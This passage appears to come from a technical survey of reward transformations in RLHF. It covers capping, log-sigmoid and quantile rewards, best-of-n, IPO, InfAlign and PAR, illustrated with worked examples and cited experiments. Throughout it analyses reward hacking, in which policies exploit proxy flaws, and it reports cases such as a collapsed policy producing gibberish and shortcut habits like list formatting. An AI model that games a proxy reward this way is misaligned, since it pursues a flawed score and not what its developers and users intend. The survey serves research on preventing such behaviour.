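A policy that always gives that output reaches the bound. If the output is an exploit, scoring highly only because of a flaw in the proxy, it remains optimal under every strictly increasing $f$. Bending the scale can help only if something else stops the policy from reaching the optimum, such as a KL penalty, early stopping or limited capacity. The shape of $f$ then determines how much the policy gains from the exploit compared with legitimate improvements.

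### A worked example with a rare exploit

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs. A is poor, B is good, and C is a rare exploit.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy weights each output by $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(f(R)/\beta)$. With $\beta=1$ and raw rewards, the weights are 0.70 for A, $0.29\,e^2\approx2.14$ for B and $0.01\,e^8\approx29.8$ for C. Capping the reward at 2 reduces C's weight to $0.01\,e^2\approx0.07$. A smoother alternative is the log-sigmoid $f(R)=\log\sigma(R-2)$, which is nearly a straight line well below 2 and flattens above it. The next table shows the optimal policies.

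| Reward | $\beta$ | A | B | C | KL divergence | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0 | 0.28 |
| Raw | 1 | 2% | 7% | 91% | 3.95 | −0.85 |
| Capped at 2 | 1 | 24% | 73% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Log-sigmoid | 1 | 35% | 61% | 4% | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Raw | 2.33 | 41% | 40% | 18% | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.75 | 25% | 69% | 6% | 0.45 | 0.63 |

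Comparing the policies at $\beta=1$ is unfair because both transformations also shrink the reward gaps, which has much the same effect as a stronger penalty. Both seem to remove almost all of the problem at this setting, but the raw-reward policy has moved almost nine times as far from the reference policy, in KL divergence, as the capped-reward policy.

A fair comparison requires adjusting $\beta$ so that every policy has the same divergence, as in the last two rows and the row for the cap. At a divergence of 0.45, the policy trained on the raw reward puts 18% of its probability on the exploit, and the policy trained on the capped reward puts 3%. At $\beta=1$, the gap between them is 89 percentage points, of which about 73 come from the capped policy staying closer to the reference and only 16 from the shape of the function. Those 16 points still matter, because at this divergence the raw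 reward makes the policy worse than the reference and the cap makes it much better. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, make this kind of comparison for log-sigmoid rewards by training at several penalty strengths.

A strictly increasing function no longer prevents the exploit once the penalty is weak enough. At $\beta=0.1$, the log-sigmoid policy chooses the exploit, C, 97% of the time. The cap isn't strictly increasing. It gives B and C the same reward, so their relative probabilities stay at 29 to 1, and C never exceeds 3.3% however small $\beta$ becomes. The drawback is that the cap would hold C to the same limit even if C were an excellent answer.

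A nonlinear function also makes the optimal policy depend on constant offsets in the reward again. Adding 5 to all three proxy rewards leaves the raw-reward policy unchanged. With the cap at 2, all three outputs then earn 2, so the optimal policy is the reference policy. With the log-sigmoid and the same offset, the policy stays within about one percentage point of the reference. Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine this offset for any prompt, so Wang and colleagues subtract the score of a chosen reference response to the same prompt before applying their function.

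### Best-of-n ignores the scale

Best-of-n sampling uses the reward only to find the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs. An increasing transformation leaves the same output on top, so it never changes the result. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive the exact distribution. Let $Q(y)$ be the probability that a random output from the reference policy scores no higher than $y$, and let $Q_-(y)$ be the probability that it scores strictly lower. All $n$ samples score no higher than $y$ with probability $Q(y)^n$, and all score lower with probability $Q_-(y)^n$. If no two outputs have the same score, then

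$$\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}(y)=Q(y)^n-Q_-(y)^n.$$

In the example, $Q$ is 0.70 for A, 0.99 for B and 1 for C. Best-of-4 therefore gives A with probability $0.70^4\approx0.24$, B with probability $0.99^4-0.70^4\approx0.72$ and C with probability $1-0.99^4\approx0.04$. The best-of-4 policy's divergence from the reference policy is 0.45, and its average true reward is 0.68, close to the result with the cap. The probabilities would be the same if the exploit's score were 800 instead of 8.

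The usual formula for the divergence, $\log n-(n-1)/n$, would give 0.64 here. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that later proofs showed this formula is only an upper bound. The bound is close to the true divergence when every output has a low probability, which is usually the case for long texts.

For rare outputs, $Q$ and $Q_-$ differ only by the small amount $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so the difference of powers is approximately a derivative:

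$$\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}(y)\approx n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,Q(y)^{n-1}=n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\big((n-1)\log Q(y)\big).$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling gives the same distribution as the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning with reward $\log Q(y)$ and penalty strength $\beta=1/(n-1)$. Here $Q(y)$ is the output's *quantile*, its rank among the reference policy's outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. Drawing more samples corresponds to weakening the penalty.

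The logarithm is concave, so a given gain in quantile raises the reward more for a bad output than for a good one. Moving from the 1st to the 2nd percentile raises $\log Q$ by $\log 2$, as much as moving from the median to the top. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this emphasis on avoiding bad outputs, together with the invariance to scale, makes the log-quantile reward harder to exploit.

The exact reward has an additional term of at most $\log n/(n-1)$ for outputs that are likely to occur more than once among the samples. In the three-output example, leaving out this term would reduce B's probability from 72% to 53%. Sessa and colleagues found it unimportant in their language-model experiments and dropped it.

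BOND trains a policy to imitate best-of-n, so that it needs only one sample in use. It estimates an output's reward quantile as the fraction of a few reference samples that score no higher. Taking the best of two outputs from a policy that already matches best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4, so BOND can repeat a small improvement many times. Ten perfect rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024, so training on an imperfect proxy still requires deciding when to stop.

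### Win rates as a goal

In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) argue that maximising an average reward makes little sense when the reward comes only from preferences, because preferences determine the order of outputs but not the distances between them. They propose maximising the *win rate*, the chance that an output from the trained policy beats one from the reference policy.

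This argument is strongest when annotators are perfectly consistent. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons can contain more information than noiseless ones. If annotators disagree more often about outputs of similar quality, in exactly the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, enough comparisons determine the gaps in quality between outputs as well as their order, but with other kinds of noise they may not.

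When every output is rare, the chance that $y$ beats a random reference output is its quantile, so the win rate is the average of $Q(y)$. The best policy at a given KL divergence is therefore proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(cQ(y))$ for some constant $c$. Best-of-n uses $\log Q$ instead and has a win rate of

$$\int_0^1 u\cdot n u^{n-1}\,du=\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Gui and colleagues calculate that the win rate of best-of-n is always within one percentage point of the best possible at the same divergence. Wins are judged by the reward used for selection, so if that reward is a flawed proxy, best-of-n is nearly optimal at winning under the proxy. They also point out that win rate is the wrong goal when rewards have a meaningful scale, because it counts narrow and large wins equally.

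Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study the true win rate of best-of-n when the proxy misjudges some comparisons. Huang and colleagues had earlier measured the proxy's error by its squared distance from the true reward and found best-of-n suboptimal. Sriraman and Block object that rescaling the proxy changes this error without changing which output best-of-n selects. They instead measure how often the proxy and the true reward rank two random reference outputs differently. If the rankings rarely differ, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ achieves the highest true win rate possible with that much error.

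Too large an $n$ still leads to reward hacking. In the A, B, C example, the proxy misorders only about 2% of random pairs. The true win rate, counting ties as half, peaks at 76% with $n=9$. With $n=100$, best-of-n returns the exploit 63% of the time and the true win rate falls to 32%. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that limits how much more likely an output can become than it was under the reference policy, and they prove that its performance does not decline as $n$ grows. They also show that a low rate of disagreement does not guarantee a high average true reward, because a few misjudged outputs may be extremely bad.

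### The logit inside Bradley–Terry rewards

A developer who applies no function to a Bradley–Terry reward is still using a nonlinear transformation of people's preferences, according to Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Let $p(y\succ y')$ be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$, and let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote the outputs for comparison. They study the objective

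$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. Choose the *logit*, $\Psi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is the inverse of the sigmoid $\sigma$. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, $p(y\succ y')=\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$, and the logit recovers the difference in rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[r(y)-r(y')\big]=r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}[r(y')].$$

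The last term is the same for every output $y$, so it does not affect which policy is optimal. Standard RLHF therefore maximises the average logit of the preference probabilities.

The logit greatly stretches differences near certainty. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the reward, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. Wang and colleagues calculate that with $\beta=1$, the second improvement makes an output ten times more likely relative to its alternative, even though people would hardly notice the difference in quality and a reward model probably can't detect it reliably. If the reward were the logarithm of the winning probability, the factor would be only 1.01.

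If everyone prefers $y$ to $y'$, the Bradley–Terry model can fit this only with an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy then never produces $y'$, whatever the value of $\beta$. A small data set can look unanimous by chance even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer $y$, three independent comparisons all favour it with probability $0.8^3\approx0.51$.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think that ordinary RLHF partly avoids this problem because its reward models underfit, so they give finite reward gaps where a perfect fit would give infinite ones. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so it lacks this protection.

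The paper instead proposes the identity, $\Psi(p)=p$. The reward is then the probability of beating a random output from $\mu$, which always lies between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference. Suppose there are two outputs, everyone prefers the first, and both $\mu$ and the reference policy choose each half the time. The first output has a reward of $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times1=0.75$, because it ties with itself half the time, and the second has a reward of 0.25. The optimal probability of the first output is $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$, which is 62% at $\beta=1$ and 99% at $\beta=0.1$. With the logit, it would be 100% at both values of $\beta$.

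The resulting method, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), also trains directly on comparisons. For each pair, it takes the gap in log-probability between the preferred output and the other, and measures how much larger this gap is under the policy than under the reference policy. DPO keeps pushing this increase higher, while IPO pulls it towards $1/(2\beta)$. In small simulations with three possible outputs, DPO converged on the output that consistently won at every penalty strength, whereas IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. The results matched the theory, but the simulations did not involve language models.

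*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports a later result that a version of IPO that trains on the current policy's outputs is equivalent to Nash-MD, a game-theoretic method that searches for a policy no other policy beats on average.

The identity makes the penalty work properly but does not correct flaws in the preferences. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, an output's probability of beating a random output increases with its reward, so the two rank individual outputs identically. If the proxy in the A, B, C example describes the annotators' preferences and $\mu$ is the reference policy, the identity gives rewards of 0.38, 0.76 and 0.99. At the same divergence of 0.45 as before, which now requires $\beta\approx0.20$, the exploit has a probability of 7%, compared with 18% with the raw reward and 3% with the cap.

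### InfAlign: calibrate, then transform

Developers may draw several outputs from a trained model and keep the best, while an attacker may try many times and keep the most harmful. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) chooses the reward transformation to suit the procedure that will follow training. It aims to maximise the trained policy's win rate against the reference policy after both have gone through that procedure.

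They first prove that a suitable reward always exists. If $\pi^*$ is the policy that best achieves the goal under a KL penalty, then training on the reward $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ leads to $\pi^*$, by the formula for the KL-penalised optimum. This is not yet a usable method, because calculating the reward requires knowing $\pi^*$ already. The practical version has three steps:

1. For each training prompt, draw 100 outputs from the reference policy. Replace the reward of any new output by the share of these that it beats, counting ties as half. This step is called calibration.
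2. Apply a function $\Phi$ to the calibrated reward $u$.
3. Train with PPO and a KL penalty on $\Phi(u)$.

Calibration estimates the quantile, so it removes the undetermined offset for each prompt, and no increasing transformation of the original reward affects the result. If the reference policy rarely produces any given output, its calibrated rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. The relation between $\Phi$, the KL divergence and the win rate is then the same for every model and reward, so a developer can calculate which $\Phi$ to use before training.

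Several earlier objectives correspond to particular choices of $\Phi$. The identity gives the IPO objective, with wins decided by the reward model, and the logarithm gives the best-of-n distribution. Both are optimal or nearly optimal for the win rate of single outputs. Balashankar and colleagues find that the convex function $e^{10u}$ is close to optimal when the developer will keep the best of four samples. It gives a small improvement at the 90th percentile about 55 times the weight of an equal one at the median, because the weaker samples will be discarded. If an attacker will keep the worst of four, the concave function $-e^{-10u}$ is a good choice, since it gives similar emphasis to the 10th percentile.

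They tested the method with versions of PaLM 2, using a larger reward model as the judge and comparing policies across a range of KL divergences. Best-of-4 win rates were up to 3% higher than the best competing method's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarisation, while worst-of-4 win rates on harmlessness were up to 5% higher. Calibration without a further transformation did about as well as GRPO on the ordinary win rate. Calibration took about 29% of the total training time.

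Using a finite number of reference samples also caps the reward. Any output that beats all 100 samples gets a calibrated reward of 1, however high its score. An exploit therefore gets no more reward than a good answer that also beats every sample, although $e^{10u}$ still rewards the policy heavily for beating them all.

Balashankar and colleagues report that calibration makes reward hacking less likely. They added a stock phrase, such as "Sure", to the preferred responses in the training data, then tested the reward models on pairs where the phrase appeared in the worse response. Calibrated reward models were more accurate than uncalibrated ones. Exact calibration cannot reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt, so this gain must come from how they trained or estimated the calibrated models rather than from the transformation itself. The test also did not measure whether a policy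 trained against these reward models overoptimised.

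## Capping and saturating rewards to limit overoptimisation

A cap gives every output above a chosen score the same reward. With a saturating function, each further point of proxy reward adds less reward than the one before. Both weaken the incentive to seek the proxy's highest scores, some of which are mistakes. In the earlier example with a rare exploit, a cap cut the exploit's probability from 18% to 3% at the same KL divergence.

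### Why the top of the scale is dangerous

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes one such mistake. A reward model placed a wrong answer at the 99.8th percentile of all the responses it scored. The answer was long and contained several steps of mathematical reasoning, but it did not reach the correct result or follow the required format.

Errors like this do more damage than errors among lower-scoring outputs. A one-point overestimate multiplies an output's weight in the KL-penalised optimum by the same factor whatever its score. But high-scoring outputs already have most of the weight, so overestimating them shifts much more probability. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors among high-scoring outputs. When the proxy was inaccurate for those outputs, the win rate looked acceptable close to the initial policy but collapsed as the KL divergence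 grew.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty may fail to contain errors in the proxy reward. The proxy reward is $R=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A random variable $Z$ is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that $e^{at}\Pr(Z>t)\to\infty$ for every $a>0$. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite average, then for any reward level and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average proxy reward above that level and a KL divergence from the reference below that limit.

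The proof constructs such a policy. Let $q_t$ be the reference policy's chance of writing an output that scores above $t$. Raise this chance to $c/t$, keeping the relative probabilities of the outputs on each side of $t$ unchanged. These outputs score more than $t$, so the average reward rises by about $c$ or more. For large $t$, the KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{q_t}.$$

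With a heavy tail, $\log(1/q_t)$ grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so as $t$ increases, the divergence shrinks to zero but the gain does not. The table compares a heavy tail, $q_t=t^{-3}$, with an exponential one, $q_t=e^{-t}$, for $c=1$.

| Threshold $t$ | New chance of exceeding $t$ | Heavy tail: gain | Heavy tail: KL | Exponential tail: gain | Exponential tail: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
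| 100 | 1% | 1.5 | 0.082 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.5 | 0.0017 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can barely change when the divergence is this small. The policy then gets an enormous proxy reward but no more true reward than the reference policy, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. Adjusting $\beta$ does not help. In the formula for the penalised optimum, the normalising sum $Z(x)$ is the reference policy's average of $\exp(R/\beta)$. When $R$ is heavy-tailed, this average is infinite for every $\beta$, so no optimum exists.

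If $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues find the same contrast between light and heavy tails, under slightly stronger conditions, when a developer keeps only outputs that score above a rising threshold. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, so the average true reward of the selected outputs falls back to its starting value.

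Independence is a strong assumption. In one of their examples, the true reward has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with variance 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, yet nearly all the highest proxy scores go to outputs in that middle range, so selecting ever higher scores brings the average true reward back to zero.

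### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. They examined scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, but it was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens had heavy tails.

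They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly, because random samples rarely reach the extreme tail. The best one scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for Llama's usual output, but Llama would produce it with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out worse cases. But if light tails are typical, the theorem does not explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the overoptimisation came from proxy errors that depend on the output's quality, since the features that make a proxy overrate an output may also make the output worse.

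### What a bound on the reward changes

A bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed. If every output's reward lies within an interval of length $B$, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy with a KL divergence of $K$ from the reference policy can exceed the reference's average reward by at most $B\sqrt{K/2}$. With $B=1$ and $K=0.02$, the limit is 0.1. Large gains in the transformed reward therefore require a divergence that the developer can detect and penalise.

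This guarantee does not cover the true reward. In the rare-exploit example, the exploit's proxy reward was 8, so a cap at 8 would have changed nothing. A bound reduces the incentive to produce an exploit only if it takes effect below the exploit's score.

The bound must also apply to each output's reward, not to the average. Kwa and colleagues consider applying a sigmoid to the policy's average reward. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can bring that average close to saturation with very little KL divergence. Real improvements would then add almost nothing to the objective but still incur the KL penalty. They also doubt that adjusting $\beta$ to hold the divergence at a fixed target would help, because the policy could still earn more reward by making its exploits more extreme while its ordinary quality declines.

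These results all concern which policies exist or are optimal, but a training run may not find those policies. An exploit the policy never samples has no direct effect on a policy-gradient update.

### Rewarding outputs that beat a reference

Wang and colleagues derive a saturating reward from the goal of sampling good outputs, where an output is good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. By Bayes' rule, the reference policy's distribution over good outputs is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$. Raising the second factor to the power $1/\beta$ lets the developer control how strongly training favours good outputs:

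$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}.$$

The KL-penalised optimum for a reward $u$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(u/\beta)$, so the two match if $u=\log p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of beating a reference response with score $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is $\sigma(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x))$. The reward is therefore

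$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

which they call the *log-sigmoid-centred* (LSC) transformation. Its slope with respect to the raw score is $1-\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, the chance that the output still loses to the reference. An extra point of raw score is worth almost a full point for an output that nearly always loses, half a point for one that ties, and a hundredth of a point for one that wins 99% of the time.

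At $\beta=1$, raising an output's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9%, as in the earlier comparison, therefore multiplies its relative probability by 1.01 with LSC and by 10 with the raw reward. The two rewards behave similarly at the bottom of the scale, where going from a 1% to a 10% chance of winning multiplies the relative probability by 10 with LSC and by 11 with the raw reward.

The reference should be good but achievable, and within the range where the reward model is reliable. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used the 85th percentile of the initial model's scores on each prompt. They sampled 64 responses to each training prompt, trained one small predictor for the mean score and another for the standard deviation, and calculated the percentile from the two predictions. For harmlessness, they used a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that".

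The logarithm also gives a natural way to combine several goals, because adding the transformed rewards gives the logarithm of the product of the probabilities. If judgements of the different qualities are independent for a given output, that product is the chance that the output is good in every respect, so the sum works as a logical AND. For example, a response that beats its helpfulness reference 90% of the time and its harmlessness reference 90% of the time has the same total raw reward as one with rates of 45% and 99%. The chance of being good on both counts is 81% for the first response and 45% for the second, so at $\beta=1$ the transformed sum favours the first by a factor of 1.8.

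### Tests of the log-sigmoid-centred reward

Wang and colleagues trained the smallest version of PaLM 2 with PPO at several KL penalty strengths, using reward models with 220 million parameters. They evaluated the results separately with a much larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with a medium-sized PaLM 2 model that compared pairs of responses. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every KL level, for both helpfulness and harmlessness and with both evaluators.

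At matched KL divergence, the policy trained on the transformed reward produced fewer outputs with very high or very low proxy scores. It also used two known shortcuts much less often. Policies trained on the raw helpfulness reward tended to format answers as lists, and those trained on the raw harmlessness reward often told users to consult a doctor, therapist or other professional.

For the two goals combined, the transformed sum also did better than the raw sum under best-of-n sampling with up to 191 samples. Applying an increasing function to a single reward can't change which output best-of-n selects, but transforming two rewards before adding them can change which output has the highest total. Best-of-n stays fairly close to the initial model, so this gain probably comes from the AND effect rather than from reduced overoptimisation. With PPO, the transformed sum's advantage became much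 larger at high KL divergence.

Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid left performance unchanged, as expected for an offset that depends only on the prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference made performance worse than with the raw reward. Preference data determine rewards only up to a constant that can differ for each prompt, as *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) also notes, so a fixed reference of zero may be far too low for one prompt and far too high for another.

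### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose two design principles: the reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, *Preference As Reward* (PAR), applies a sigmoid to the difference between the output's score and those of $M$ responses from the initial model:

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big).$$

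The transformed reward is the sigmoid of the difference between the reward model's scores for the output and for a reference response from the initial model. This is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the output beats the reference response. At the start of training the difference is usually close to zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. The default was ten reference responses per prompt, but one worked about as well.

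One reason to bound rewards is that PPO's value function has to predict them. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make those predictions inaccurate, which makes the advantages erratic and the policy updates too aggressive. They prove that the variance of the return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ if every token's reward is smaller than 1 in size. With their discount factor of 0.999, this limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much about their experiments. A much tighter bound follows more simply from PAR giving a single reward between 0 and 1. Ignoring the KL penalties, the variance of that reward cannot exceed 0.25.

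The main comparison used Gemma2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, trained for one epoch on about 33,000 prompts. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test. DeepSeek-V3 judged both.

| Reward | Win rate | Length relative to initial model | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model, no PPO | 50.00% | 1.0 | 4.56 |
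| Raw | 0.10% | 2.2 | 1.93 |
| Clipped | 0.00% | 3.4 | 1.26 |
| Standardised | 0.03% | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| LSC | 47.56% | 1.7 | 4.82 |
| Min-max | 66.98% | 1.3 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.81% | 1.3 | 5.06 |

Training on the raw reward led to a complete breakdown. One policy wrote almost meaningless sentences full of technical and cosmic vocabulary when asked for slides on chip design in aerospace.

Standardisation subtracts the running mean of the rewards and divides by their running standard deviation. This only shifts and scales the reward, so an exploit keeps its full advantage relative to other outputs. Clipping restricts rewards to within one standard deviation of the running mean, but these limits rise with the policy's scores. If the mean rises from 0 to 6 and the standard deviation stays at 2, the upper limit rises from 2 to 8. Fu and colleagues instead capped the raw reward at fixed values and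 found that lower caps substantially reduced reward hacking.

Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest reward seen so far and divides by the range. While the range stays constant, this is also only a shift and a scaling, yet it did nearly as well as PAR, possibly because it strengthens the KL penalty. If raw rewards span 20 points, the penalty coefficient of 0.005 used in these experiments has the same effect as 0.1 on the raw scale. In a separate experiment with raw rewards, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. PAR also shrinks reward gaps, by a factor of at least four, so part of its advantage over the raw reward may come from the stronger effective penalty.

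In a second epoch, the min-max policy's win rate declined while PAR's stayed high. PAR improved the peak win rate only slightly. Its main benefit was that the policy stayed good for longer, so it mattered less when the developer stopped training.

### Weaker effects with GRPO

Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with the raw reward on four base models. With PPO, the raw reward led to collapse on Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and PAR prevented it. On Qwen3-4B-Base neither reward caused a collapse, and PAR had no clear advantage.

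The effect was smaller with GRPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate with the raw reward fell from about 68% to 52% late in training. With PAR it also declined but ended near 62%, below the 74% that DPO reached. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw reward finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 84% against 81%. The judge in these experiments was GPT-5-nano. Two of the paper's authors also judged 200 PAR responses from the PPO runs and gave win rates of 70% and 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.

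GRPO has no value function, so these results support the idea that PAR helps partly by making the value function easier to train. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may also undo some of the saturation, because it enlarges reward gaps when a group's rewards are close together.

### Why the two studies disagree about the log-sigmoid

Wang and colleagues found LSC better than the raw reward at every KL level. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, it did not prevent overoptimisation and finished slightly below the initial model. These findings conflict partly because they use different baselines. Fu and colleagues also found LSC far better than the raw reward, and its MT-Bench score was above the initial model's. However, its responses had grown by 73%, which the length-adjusted win rate penalises.

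The shape of the two functions near their upper limits cannot explain why LSC did worse than PAR. The next table shows how much of a one-point gap in raw score each function preserves at different distances from the reference score.

| Two scores, relative to the reference | Gap after sigmoid | Gap after log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −5 and −4 | 0.011 | 0.989 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.231 | 0.380 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

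Well above the reference, the sigmoid and log-sigmoid are almost identical apart from a constant. Below it, the sigmoid levels off at 0, while the log-sigmoid falls without limit. LSC therefore breaks the principle that rewards should be bounded, and very bad outputs could still produce large negative rewards that disturb the value function. But Wang and colleagues also used PPO with a value function and got good results, so this can't be the whole explanation.

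The position of the reference may also matter. If the initial model's scores on a prompt are normal with a standard deviation of 2, LSC's reference, the 85th percentile, is about 2.1 above the mean. LSC's slope at an average response therefore starts at about 0.89, close to the slope of 1 for raw rewards. PAR with one average reference response starts at a slope of 0.25. With the same KL coefficient, LSC therefore pushes the policy away from the initial model much more strongly early in training.

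The choice of penalty therefore matters. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty and compared policies at similar KL divergences, whereas Fu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.005 in their main comparison and evaluated every method after one epoch. A method may perform well at a moderate distance from the initial model but drift too far from it under such a weak penalty. The studies also used different models, data and judges. Testing PAR and LSC with the same reference at several penalty strengths would show how much of the disagreement comes from the functions themselves.

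### The cost of a misplaced reference

The reward saturates while the policy still has much to learn if the reference is too low, and a reference that is too high makes LSC nearly a straight line, which gives little protection against overoptimisation. A high reference causes a different problem for PAR because its sigmoid is also flat at the bottom. On a difficult prompt where every output scores four or five points below the reference, PAR preserves only about 1% of a one-point gap. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, a steep sigmoid shifted three points to the right learned slowly at first and later led to reward hacking.

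The same group measured where the reward model became unreliable. Its predicted probability that a response would beat the initial model's response tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score about 1.4 points above the reference. Above 0.8, higher predictions did not reliably mean better responses. A developer could use this measurement to decide where saturation should begin, but would need judgements from outside the reward model.

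*Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) chooses the position and width of the transition from data. Its reward has a slope close to 1 well below a target $T$ and gradually flattens above it. One function with these properties is $\eta\log\sigma((R-T)/\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the width. The method calculates the target from the reward model's scores on real samples and sets the width to half the interquartile range of those scores. A wider transition retains more of the signal from good outputs but also rewards exploits more. For example, the log-sigmoid function's slope four points above the target is 0.02 with $\eta=1$ and 0.21 with $\eta=3$.

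### Lost signal among good outputs

Saturation discards information about which good outputs are best. This can do a lot of harm if the reward model ranks those outputs accurately, but little if it doesn't. *Chasing the Tail* finds that a reward model can guide training well as long as it ranks high-quality outputs accurately. It may therefore be better to make the reward model more accurate on high-scoring outputs than to flatten their scores, though this requires new data or better scoring criteria.

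Clipping makes the reward a worse proxy in tasks where extreme rewards reflect real outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, where a few huge gains and losses can determine the overall profit. If the developer clips each reward, the agent has no reason to prefer a huge gain to a moderate one, or a moderate loss to a ruinous one. Clipping is less of a concern when the raw score was never the real goal, as in Atari games, where researchers commonly clip changes in the score to between −1 and 1.

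### Slow learning when rewards are too similar

Even a perfectly accurate reward can be hard to learn from if it gives likely outputs nearly the same score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the *reward variance*, the variance of the rewards for outputs sampled from the policy. This is different from the variance of the gradient estimate, which baselines reduce. For policy-gradient training with exact gradients and very small steps, they prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

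$$\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

An eightfold fall in reward variance therefore doubles this lower bound. The bound applies to both the proxy and the true reward. When the variance is small, the gradient and its rate of change are both small, so training cannot quickly move to a steeper region.

Their main experiment included a direct test of compression. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and made a version that ranked every output in the same order but with smaller gaps between scores. They also trained ordinary proxies on varying amounts of data from the initial policy. They put all the rewards on a common scale and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO.

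| Reward | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed true reward | 100% | 0.111 |
| True reward | 100% | 0.256 |
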